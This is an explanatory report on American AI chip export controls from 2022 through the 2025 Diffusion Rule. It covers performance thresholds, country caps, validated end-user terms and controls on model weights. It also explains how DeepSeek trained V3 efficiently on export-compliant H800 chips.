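# The 2025 fight over the AI Diffusion Rule and chip export controls after DeepSeek

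## How the United States controlled AI chips before 2025

Export controls require a government license to send certain goods or technology abroad. Since October 2022, the United States has applied them to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence, chiefly to keep the best ones out of China. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration extended the system to most of the world with the Diffusion Rule. A week later, a Chinese company, DeepSeek, released a model that rivaled the best American ones. Understanding the dispute that followed requires some knowledge of what AI chips do and how the 2022 and 2023 rules restricted them.

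### The chips and the reach of American law

An AI chip is a processor that performs an enormous number of multiplications and additions at once. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of those in large data centers and pays the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them. AMD is its smaller American rival, and Huawei is the leading Chinese designer.

Training a model means using data to adjust its billions of internal numbers (its weights) over and over until its outputs improve. This takes a great deal of simple arithmetic. McGuire (2025), in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, estimates that the computing power behind a leading training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. The Diffusion Rule restricted the export of a model's weights if training it took more than 10^26 operations, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion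 as Biden Exits* (2025). Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can do at most about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take one H100 about 3,200 years, or 10,000 of them a little under four months. In practice, chips sit idle some of the time waiting for data, and developers buy more than 10,000. By June 2025 the Colossus data center of Elon Musk's company xAI held 150,000 H100s and 80,000 newer chips, according to Khan, Burga and colleagues (2025), in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*.

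TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and many reach customers without passing through the United States. The United States still controls their export through the foreign direct product rule. The rule covers an item made abroad if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is itself such a product. Since every factory that can make leading chips depends on American software or machines, TSMC needs an American license to send a controlled chip from Taiwan to China.

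The same rule bars Huawei from having its own advanced designs made in Taiwan, so Huawei must rely on Chinese factories. American, Japanese and Dutch controls on chipmaking machines have held those factories back. *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, a legal account of the 2022 rule, describes a restriction on using, making and developing such chips. Even so, by McGuire's account, TSMC illicitly made nearly three million chip dies (the bare pieces of silicon) for Huawei in 2023 and 2024.

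A license requirement allows an export only if the government approves it. The exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, and BIS decides together with other departments. Under a published policy of presumed approval, BIS normally grants the license. Under a presumption of denial it normally refuses, and in between it weighs each case. BIS can also write to a single company to require a license for a given product. It did this to Nvidia and AMD in late August 2022, weeks before it published any general rule, as Wilson Sonsini noted in *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). Because the executive branch makes all these decisions, an administration that wants to allow sales of a controlled chip to China can do so by granting the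 licenses.

### October 2022: fast chips with slower links

The general rule came on October 7, 2022, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It also covered chipmaking equipment, but its chip provisions are the ones that matter here. A chip needed a license for China, under a presumption of denial, if it met two conditions together:

- it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, not counting its links to memory;
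- its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to at least 4,800.

The formula multiplies operations per second by the bit length of the numbers because chips can trade precision for speed. A processor that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers can typically perform 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both give a result of 4,800. Without the multiplication, a company could change a chip's legal status by advertising its speed for a different number format.

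The condition on links (the interconnect) made sense because thousands of chips training one model must keep exchanging partial results, and a chip sits idle while it waits for the others' results. In principle, slow links make a poor training cluster even out of fast chips. But the rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so a chip of any speed could be exported to China as long as its links stayed under 600.

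Nvidia used this opening to adapt its two leading chips, the A100 and the H100, into versions for China called the A800 and the H800, with links of 400 gigabytes a second. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives the original speed as 600 for both chips. That is correct for the A100, but the H100's links ran at 900, so the H800's were less than half as fast. The H800 kept the H100's speed at 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, which was more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

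The slower links hindered training somewhat, but engineers can arrange a training run so that chips exchange less data, or exchange it while they calculate. Within a year, BIS concluded that chips the 2022 rule didn't cover offered "nearly comparable" capability for training models. DeepSeek later used H800s bought while they were legal, and this became important in 2025.

### October 2023: slower chips with fast memory

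BIS rewrote the test in October 2023. It dropped interconnect altogether, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) announced, and put two measures of the chip's arithmetic in its place. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines the first, total processing performance or TPP, as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

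MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate, in trillions a second, of "multiply-accumulate" steps, in which it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Industry counts such a step as two operations, hence the 2. So one can usually take the operations per second on the data sheet and multiply by the bit length. (Data sheets often advertise a doubled figure that applies only when many of the numbers are zero. The rule uses the ordinary one.) For the H100, and for the H20, the chip that Nvidia went on to build for China under this rule:

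- H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800
- H20: 148 × 16 ≈ 2,370

The 8-bit speeds, 1,979 and 296 trillion operations per second, give the same results. The H20's speeds come from Architects' Tech Alliance's *Analysis of Nvidia’s China‑Specific Cut‑Down GPUs*.

The other measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area, in square millimeters, of the chip's logic silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors. The H100's die covers about 814 square millimeters, so its density is 15,800 / 814, or 19.4. The H20 uses the same die with much of its capacity switched off, so its density is 2,370 / 814, or 2.9.

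For data-center chips bound for China, the rule sorted the results into two tiers:

- **License, with a presumption of denial:** TPP of 4,800 or more, or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more.
- **Advance notice to BIS, which then has 25 days to object:** TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The H100 and H800 exceed the threshold for the license tier several times over. The H20 falls outside both the license and notification tiers, because its TPP is about 30 points, or little more than one percent, below 2,400 and its density of 2.9 is just under 3.2. Nvidia could therefore ship it without getting a license or notifying the government. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* on November 9, before the new rule took effect, that Nvidia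 already had samples.

BIS used the density test to stop buyers from replacing one forbidden chip with several smaller ones. If Nvidia had cut the H100's die into four, each quarter would have had a TPP of about 3,950, below the 4,800 threshold, and a customer could have bought four times as many. But each quarter would still have had a density of 19.4 and needed a license. The test also made compliance expensive. A chip with the H20's TPP needs at least 740 square millimeters of die area to stay below 3.2, so Nvidia had to use nearly as much silicon as an H100 for a chip with 15 percent of the H100's speed.

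Some numbers in the later debate are confusing because the rules had more than one threshold. Khan and colleagues put the H100 and its successor, the H200, at almost ten times the export limit, and McGuire puts the H200 at nine times. These figures are consistent with the 1,600 threshold, which applies to dense chips. The same chips are at about 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold.

The table compares the main chips in the dispute. The memory figures for the H100, H200 and B200 come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, and the H20's memory and interconnect figures come from Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations*. The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the generation after the H100 and H200, and its TPP is based on 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second.

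| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Interconnect (GB/s) | Over the 2022 limits? | Over the 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 3.35 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 3.35 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,370 | 4.0 | 900 | No | No |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8.0 | 1,800 | Yes | Yes |

The H20 has by far the lowest TPP of the chips in the table, but its interconnect is as fast as the H100's and its memory is faster. The 2023 rule set no limit on interconnect or memory speed. Whether that matters depends on what the buyer wants the chip for.

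Memory speed matters little for training. A chip in training processes data in large batches and uses each number it fetches from memory in many calculations, so its arithmetic speed usually limits how fast it can work. By that measure, a Chinese company would need nearly seven H20s to replace one H100, or about 67,000 to match a cluster of 10,000.

Inference, which means running the finished model, is different because a language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights again for each token. A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes, which the H20, at 4 terabytes a second, reads in 17.5 milliseconds. The H20 does the arithmetic for that token, about 140 billion operations, in less than half a millisecond. The H100 can do the arithmetic almost seven times faster, but this doesn't help because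 it needs 21 milliseconds to read the weights. By this simple estimate, the H20 is about a fifth faster, which is close to the result from Patel and colleagues, who reported that it was over 20 percent ahead of the H100 in running language models.

The H20's advantage shrinks as an operator serves more users at once, because the arithmetic grows with each user while the chip still reads the weights only once per pass. In the example above, the H20 loses its lead at somewhere over forty simultaneous users. It was a very good inference chip for some work and a mediocre one for other work, but it was still better than its TPP suggested.

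The title Patel and colleagues chose suggests that this was a loophole, but manufacturers can always work out from a numerical threshold what they may build, and Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, did not object to the principle. In December 2023 she said that American firms "can, will and should sell AI chips" to China, so long as the most powerful ones stayed out of reach (quoted in Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China, Clearing Nvidia and AMD*). The text of the 2023 rule also suggests that its target was training. Under a heading that states this purpose, BIS revised the thresholds to make sure that they covered chips for AI training. The rule achieved that aim, but it did much less to stop China from running models, which became the central issue in the 2025 dispute over the H20.

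In December 2024, BIS restricted exports to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in AI chips. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* lists this first among that month's changes. The restriction applied only to memory sold by itself, so it made it harder for Huawei to build chips but did not stop Nvidia from selling the H20, which contains this memory.

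### The aims, and two gaps

BIS gave military reasons for these controls. The 2022 rule cites nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, faster military decisions and the surveillance of citizens. A year later BIS put more weight on frontier models, the most capable at the time, and their possible uses in autonomous weapons, targeting and cyberattacks. Many supporters of the controls state a broader goal. McGuire describes it as maximizing the American advantage in AI by making it hard for China to develop or run models at scale. The Congressional Research Service describes an effort both to preserve the American lead in chips and AI and to slow China's military. The two aims overlap. BIS argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military research makes it hard to know where a product will end up, which is a reason to control exports to the whole country. The difference still matters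 for a chip used only to run a shopping app, which would undermine the broader goal but not the military one.

By late 2024 two ways around the controls were well known. One was diversion, in which a buyer in a third country takes legal delivery of a chip and passes it on to someone barred from having it. BIS had tried to limit this in 2023 by extending the license requirement to several dozen more countries, with a presumption of approval for most buyers there, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they took delivery. Smuggling continued, and Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, lists it among the things eroding the American lead. The other was remote access, in which a Chinese company rented time on controlled chips in another country's data center. This was lawful and needed no license because no chip crossed a border. In 2023 BIS asked cloud providers to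 comment on possible rules, including a duty to verify their customers' identities. BIS had closed neither gap when the Biden administration, in its last days, tried to extend the license requirement to nearly the whole world.

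## January 2025: the Diffusion Rule and how it was meant to work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), on January 13, 2025, a week before Donald Trump took office. It was an interim final rule, so it took legal effect at once and BIS invited comments afterwards. Exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it, and data centers had until January 15, 2026, to meet the heaviest security requirements. On May 13, two days before the first deadline, BIS announced under its new leadership that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it (Morrison Foerster), so the rule's caps never blocked a shipment.

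The rule tried to prevent diversion mainly by requiring a license for chip exports worldwide. In 2024 a buyer in Malaysia, Singapore or Poland could order H100s without a license, so BIS knew little about who ended up with them. BIS cited public reporting that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries. The new requirement covered chips in the upper tier of the 2023 thresholds, which included the H100 but not the H20. Without exceptions, the government would have had to rule on every AI server sold abroad. Most of the rule therefore consisted of exceptions, and which ones a buyer could use depended first on its country.

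### Three groups of countries

BIS put 18 foreign countries and territories in the most favored group: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS said it chose places where the government had measures against diversion and where local conditions encouraged companies to use advanced AI in ways that served the interests of the United States and its allies.

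Companies based in these places could go on buying chips without a license. The White House fact sheet, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), said they would face no restrictions, but the rule was a little stricter. A buyer had to certify that it would not pass the chips to a company outside the group, or rent them to one for training the largest models. Once a buyer's chips added up to 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s, the seller also had to send the certificate to BIS.

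The most restricted group was Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS kept the existing presumption of denial for this group.

All other countries fell in the middle group. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the number of capped countries at about 120. They included India, Israel, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and the 17 of the 27 European Union members that were not on the allied list. *Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian defense institute MP-IDSA, notes that Singapore, a trusted American partner, got the same treatment as Yemen. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025) favored keeping some system of country groups but recommended better terms for India, Israel and Poland.

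The rule treated companies according to their ownership as well as their location. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany still faced a presumption of denial, and an Indian company's data center in Germany could not use the exception for allies.

### The G42 precedent

The terms BIS offered the middle group resemble a bargain that American officials had already struck in the United Arab Emirates. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company chaired by the country's national security adviser, wanted large numbers of Nvidia chips, but it also used Huawei equipment and held stakes in Chinese technology companies. The October 2023 rule brought the Emirates under the license requirement, which let American officials hold up the chips until they were satisfied about the Chinese ties. G42 agreed to remove the Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese holdings. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42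 under a binding security agreement that the two companies had worked out with both governments.

This produced the concessions Washington wanted, but it took months of high-level attention to a single company. Saudi Arabia, India, Malaysia and others were also planning large data centers, and separate negotiations with each would have been slow for the buyers and unpredictable for the sellers. BIS had begun to standardize the process in October 2024, when it opened its validated end user program to data centers. Under that program, BIS approves a company in advance, so the company doesn't need a separate license for each shipment. The Diffusion Rule went much further. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025), it was meant to set the export and security terms for the market that would produce the world's most powerful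 AI systems.

Several of its conditions appear to generalize the terms of the G42 deal. A company seeking validated status had to show that it did not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from China. It could have no ties to the Chinese military or intelligence services, and it had to report joint ventures with Chinese companies and all but small Chinese shareholdings. The rule also provided for agreements between Washington and the company's home government.

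### Small orders and the country cap

The smallest orders to the middle group needed no license. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), one buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips in a calendar year. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit in H100s was:

26,900,000 / 15,800 ≈ 1,700

A cluster of 1,700 H100s is large for a university, but a leading AI developer could do little with it. Running at top speed, it would need nearly two years to perform 10^26 operations. According to the White House, the overwhelming majority of chip orders were below the 1,700-H100 limit.

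BIS counted orders by ultimate parent company, so a buyer could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. The buyer certified that it was within the limit, and the seller sent BIS the certificate within 30 days of shipping. For a shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s, the seller also had to notify BIS beforehand. This process was vulnerable to evasion because it relied on the buyer's own certification. Ten shell companies with no visible common owner could have ordered a total of 17,000 H100s a year without applying for a license that BIS could refuse.

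An ordinary buyer that wanted more needed a license. BIS would presume approval until the chips licensed to the whole country reached 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027:

790,000,000 / 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

Once a country had used up its cap, the Bureau of Industry and Security would refuse further licenses. Small orders and chips shipped before 2025 did not count against the cap, and a chip that broke or left the country freed up its share. The bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) included a dashboard to show how much of its allowance each country had used. Applicants had to attach a purchase order, and a license normally lapsed after one year instead of the usual four, which would have made it hard for a company to reserve part of the cap without using it.

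Every country in the group had the same cap, so India's allowance was no larger than Iceland's. A government could double its cap to about 100,000 H100s by signing an agreement with Washington. The White House said these agreements would align a country's export controls, clean energy and technology security with American policy.

Because BIS fixed the cap in TPP, the cap would have allowed fewer chips as they improved. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the basic cap allowed only 22,000 of them. But Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) pointed out that chips below the control threshold did not count toward the cap. A country that had used up its allowance could still buy any number of H20s for inference.

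Fifty thousand H100s might be enough to train a leading model. At top speed they would perform 10^26 operations in about 23 days, and in practice perhaps in two months. The cap would have worked, if at all, because it was fixed while leading developers kept increasing the computing power they used. If the biggest training runs started at 10^26 operations in early 2025 and grew 4.2-fold a year, the rate McGuire estimates, a run three years later would take about 7.4 × 10^27 operations. The same 50,000 chips would need almost five years for it, even at top speed. The cap also applied to a whole country, so its companies would have had to pool their chips to use all 50,000 on one model.

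### National validated end users

The caps applied only to buyers that BIS had not validated. A company from any country not under an arms embargo could apply to become a national validated end user, a status that came with its own chip allowance in one country. It could apply separately for each additional country. Its chips did not count against the country cap, and several such companies could operate in the same country.

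The allowance grew each quarter, from 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in the first quarter of 2025 to 1.58 billion (100,000 H100s) by the end of that year. It would have reached 4.27 billion (270,000) by the end of 2026 and stopped at 5.06 billion (320,000) in 2027. BIS estimated how large a cluster the most advanced models would require, and set the allowance about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind that. As a rough check, a national validated end user could have had about 60,000 H100s in a country in the second quarter of 2025, less than half as many as Musk's Colossus data center held.

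| Limit | TPP | In H100s | In B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 750 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 22,000 |
| Country cap after an agreement with Washington | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 44,000 |
| National validated end user, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 44,000 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 141,000 |

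In return, the company accepted many conditions, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces in full. Its data centers had to meet the US government's security standard for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The server rooms could not have windows. The site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. The company had to vet its staff for past work with Chinese government, military or intelligence bodies, give BIS a list of its customers, and account for its chips twice a year.

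It also had to explain how it could prove that the chips were still in the country. BIS suggested timing signals sent between the chips and a secure server nearby. A signal travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds cannot be more than 200 kilometers away. This was an early official use of location verification, which Congress took up later in 2025.

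The rule is inconsistent about whether the company's government also had to make commitments. Under the section on applications, BIS "may" seek assurances from that government before granting the status, but the list of conditions requires an arrangement between the two governments. If the arrangement was mandatory, a company in India could have met every security standard and still been subject to the country cap because India had no such arrangement with the United States.

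### One million chips: the limits on American cloud companies

Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could apply to become universal validated end users. A single approval would let them build data centers anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries, but they would have to give BIS 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a new one. The rule called for a decision on a complete application within 30 days.

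This status came with limits on geography instead of a fixed number of chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) states them as shares of all the controlled chips that a company owns:

- at least 75 percent in the United States and the allied countries;
- at most 7 percent in any single country outside them;
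- for an American company, at least 50 percent in the United States.

For example, an American cloud company that owns one million H100s must keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States. It may put up to 250,000 in the middle group, with no more than 70,000 in any one country. If it puts 70,000 each in India and Malaysia, it has 110,000 left for the rest of the group, enough for 70,000 in a third country and 40,000 in a fourth. If it uses all 250,000, it can place at most another 250,000 in allied countries.

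Under the same percentages, an American company that wanted to build more in the middle group would also have had to build more at home. For each chip in India, it would have needed at least seven in the United States and about 13 outside India in total, including those in the United States.

BIS measured the shares in TPP, so a company could place more chips abroad by sending its older ones. If half of the million chips were H100s and half were B200s, 7 percent would equal about 115,000 H100s or 50,000 B200s.

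One American company of this size could thus have installed more chips in India than the basic cap allowed for all of India's unvalidated buyers combined, and its rivals could have done the same. The rule was designed to allow this. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (Heim 2025), an analysis for the research organization RAND, lists among the rule's strategic effects the leading position it gave to cloud providers from the United States and its allies. An Indian customer could have had plenty of computing power as long as it rented from an approved company.

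The formula was more restrictive for smaller American companies. One with 100,000 chips could have put only 7,000 in Malaysia. For a big project there, it could instead have applied for the national status, whose allowance did not depend on how many chips a company owned elsewhere.

The rule restricted remote access to chips only for training the largest models. A validated company could not train a model with more than 10^26 operations in a middle-group country, or rent chips for that purpose to a company from outside the allied group. It could rent out chips for inference or for training smaller models, provided the customer was not a Chinese military or intelligence body or otherwise barred. A Chinese technology company could still lawfully rent H100s abroad to train a model below that threshold.

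### The first control on model weights

The Diffusion Rule included the first American export control on model weights, because a thief who copies a model's weights does not need the chips used to train it. The control covered closed models, meaning those with unpublished weights, that took 10^26 or more operations to train.

BIS used operations as a stand-in for how capable a model is. It acknowledged that better measures might come along, but a developer knows the number of operations in advance, because it sets a computing budget before training starts. The rule also explains how to count them. For each item of training data, a simple network performs about two operations per weight to produce an output and four more to work out how the weight should change. The total is:

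operations = 6 × number of weights × number of data items

Training a model with one trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens of text takes just over 10^26 operations. Meta's Llama 3.1, the largest American open model of 2024, had 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well under the threshold. BIS chose 10^26 because weaker models were already on servers worldwide and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would have done nothing. It expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities considerably easier.

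Two other provisions made the count harder to evade. If a developer used data generated by another unpublished model for more than a tenth of the training, it had to add the operations used on that model to the count. A version of the foreign direct product rule also extended the control to weights trained abroad on chips subject to American law, which in practice covered nearly any model of that size.

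Outside the allied countries, BIS would presume denial of any license for controlled weights. It argued that a single leak of weights is permanent because anyone who has them can copy them without limit, while chips have to be smuggled shipment by shipment. As an exception, companies from the allied group could store their own models in a middle-group country if the facility met the security standards. An American company could therefore run its best model on servers in Malaysia and sell access to Malaysians, but it could not give the weights to a Malaysian company. The rule placed no new restrictions on selling access over the internet in any country.

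The rule exempted open models. American export rules generally do not cover published information, and BIS followed that practice. BIS also noted that no known open model had reached 10^26 operations and that the best closed models were more capable. Small research groups used open models to study safety and defenses against cyberattacks, and small companies built products on them, including many of the best translation applications. BIS concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now". Developers could also adapt an open model freely as long as the extra training stayed within 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of a set total, whichever was higher.

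This exemption also made the threshold move. The rule released any closed model trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best open model. If someone published an open model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match using the most efficient published methods, closed models trained with fewer operations would no longer be controlled. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a stronger one was free to download. It specified that better training methods would not bring the threshold back down. The threshold could therefore only rise, and an open model from China would have loosened the American control as much as one from Meta.

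The exemption also gave developers in the middle group a reason to publish their models, since publishing a large model trained on American chips would free it from the control. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* called this an "escape hatch" and predicted that middle-group countries would turn toward open models because of it.

### Chips as leverage

BIS found that any export of advanced chips or model weights raised the risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer was a trusted company in an allied country. But foreign companies would find uses for AI that American ones would miss, and American developers might need large clusters abroad. A ban would have sacrificed these benefits. The rule was a compromise meant to keep the training of the most advanced models in the United States and close allies, while letting everyone else run models and train less advanced ones under certain conditions.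 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described it in nearly these terms when BIS announced it. The White House also had a commercial aim, that the world's AI should run on "American rails".

Governments in the middle group had reason to accept such conditions even if they disliked them, because for the time being they could not buy leading chips in quantity from anyone else. Heim describes computing power as a "strategic leverage point" in the rule's design. American companies designed the leading chips, and Washington controlled their export through the foreign direct product rule. China was the only plausible alternative supplier, and its factories could not meet demand at home. The argument for imposing terms early was that Chinese companies might later have chips to spare for export.

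The AI company Anthropic made this case when it urged the Trump administration to keep the rule. It conceded that China's newest chips were nominally competitive in computing power, but said that their makers had serious trouble producing them and that the chips used much more electricity. It argued that export controls would therefore achieve the most if the government applied them immediately, since powerful AI might arrive by 2027.

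The argument depends on how long the shortage in China would last. If Chinese manufacturers began to export in volume while the caps were still in force, they would take the orders that American suppliers had to turn down, a problem called backfill. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, an early discussion of the rule with Heim and three other specialists, included the question of whether SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, would fill the gap.

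CSIS warned of a slower danger that did not depend on China catching up. Middle-group countries might comply for now while building their own AI systems, less advanced but good enough to reduce their dependence on Washington. The rule could have brought American companies a few good years of orders under American conditions, yet left the United States with less influence afterward. BIS had set the caps only through 2027 and planned to review them every year, so it could loosen the terms if buyers began to turn elsewhere. Within days of the rule's publication, DeepSeek's new model gave both sides reason to reconsider how much the chips were worth.

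## January to April 2025: DeepSeek and the two readings of its success

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses machine learning to trade. Liang Wenfeng co-founded the fund in 2015 and started DeepSeek in 2023. DeepSeek released the language model V3 in December 2024. On January 20, 2025, the day Trump took office, it released R1, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had shown the first prominent model of this kind, o1, four months earlier. DeepSeek published the weights of V3 and R1, so anyone could download and run them.

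*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the company's own paper, compared V3 and R1 with leading American models. The fair comparison for V3 is with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and for R1 it is with o1. The scores are percentages.

| Test | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | V3 | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3 | 16.0 | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 49.9 | 65.0 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
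| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 38.8 | 50.8 | 42.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2 | 28.4 | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |

V3 scored well above its rivals in mathematics but below Claude on the other three tests. R1 matched o1 in mathematics and software but answered far fewer factual questions correctly. DeepSeek ran these tests itself but took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble reaching the model from mainland China. On January 24, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between anonymous answers, after the rankings were adjusted for writing style. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, put R1's cost at 4 percent of o1's.

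Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, was less impressed. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published that January, he judged V3 to be close to American models seven to ten months older, counting from when Anthropic trained Claude. The gap was smaller by release date, since the version of Claude in the table came out in October 2024, two months before V3.

Few people outside the field had noticed V3, but R1 drew enormous attention. By January 27, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. That day Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent, a loss of roughly $600 billion, and the Nasdaq fell more than 3 percent. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American technology companies, as Turkel recounts in *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology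 Race*.

Investors seem to have reasoned that if good models needed fewer chips, Nvidia would sell fewer. That was a prediction about worldwide demand and had little to do with whether export controls worked. It looked doubtful within weeks. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published in March, noted that Nvidia's shares had mostly recovered. Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon had meanwhile announced nearly 50 percent more spending on chips and data centers than in 2024. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in February that investors had misread R1, because reasoning models need a lot of computing power after their initial training. In March he put the need at about a hundred times what the industry had expected a year before.

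### How V3 got by on less computing power

V3's biggest saving came from a design called mixture of experts. In an ordinary ("dense") model, every weight takes part in processing every token. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, according to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Most layers of the network contain 256 small sub-networks, the experts, and one more that handles every token. The model scores the 256 for each token and sends the token to the best eight. The Diffusion Rule's formula for training operations, applied to the active weights only, shows the effect:

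6 × 37 billion weights × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Training DeepSeek's V3 took a thirtieth of the 10^26 operations at which the Diffusion Rule began to control a model's weights. Training Meta's dense Llama 3.1 on about the same amount of text took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, more than eleven times as many as V3.

A drawback of mixture of experts is that it requires a lot of communication between chips. The experts sit on different chips, so in every such layer the chips have to send each token to its experts and send the results back. On DeepSeek's cluster this took about as long as the arithmetic, so a chip that waited for the data each time would have been idle for about half of the training run. The H800's slower links made the problem worse.

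DeepSeek's main remedy was to communicate and calculate at the same time. It wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that gives each chip two tasks at once, producing outputs for one batch of data and working out changes to the weights for another. While the data for one task moves between chips, the chip does the arithmetic for the other. Nearly all of the communication then took place during calculation, but DeepSeek had to set aside 20 of the H800's 132 processing units, about 15 percent, just to move data.

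DeepSeek also reduced the amount of traffic between servers. Its cluster consisted of servers with eight H800s each, and *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model's design follows from that layout. A chip could send about 160 gigabytes a second to another chip in the same server, but only about 40 to a chip in a different one. If a token's eight experts were in eight servers, the token would cross the slow network eight times. DeepSeek therefore limited each token to experts in at most four servers. The token crosses the network once for each server, and the faster links inside the server then pass it to every expert that needs it. This reduces the maximum number of crossings per token from eight to four.

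A common way to train large models is to split each multiplication among several chips, which must then constantly exchange partial results. DeepSeek avoided this during training because it was inefficient on the H800. It saved memory in other ways, such as by recomputing some intermediate results when it needed them.

DeepSeek also saved computing time by using 8-bit arithmetic. An H800 can multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but an 8-bit number can take only 256 values. If a large group of numbers shares one scale, a single unusually big number stretches it, and the small numbers round to nearly the same value. DeepSeek divided the numbers into small groups, such as 128, and gave each group its own scale, so an outlier affected only the others in its group.

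The chip also rounded too much when it added up thousands of 8-bit products. In one of DeepSeek's trials, the error reached almost 2 percent. To reduce the error, DeepSeek moved the running total, after every 128 terms, to a part of the chip that adds with 32-bit precision. It also kept the most sensitive calculations in 16 or 32 bits. In tests on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of what it was with 16-bit arithmetic. The H100 has the same rounding problem, so these methods would help an American company just as much.

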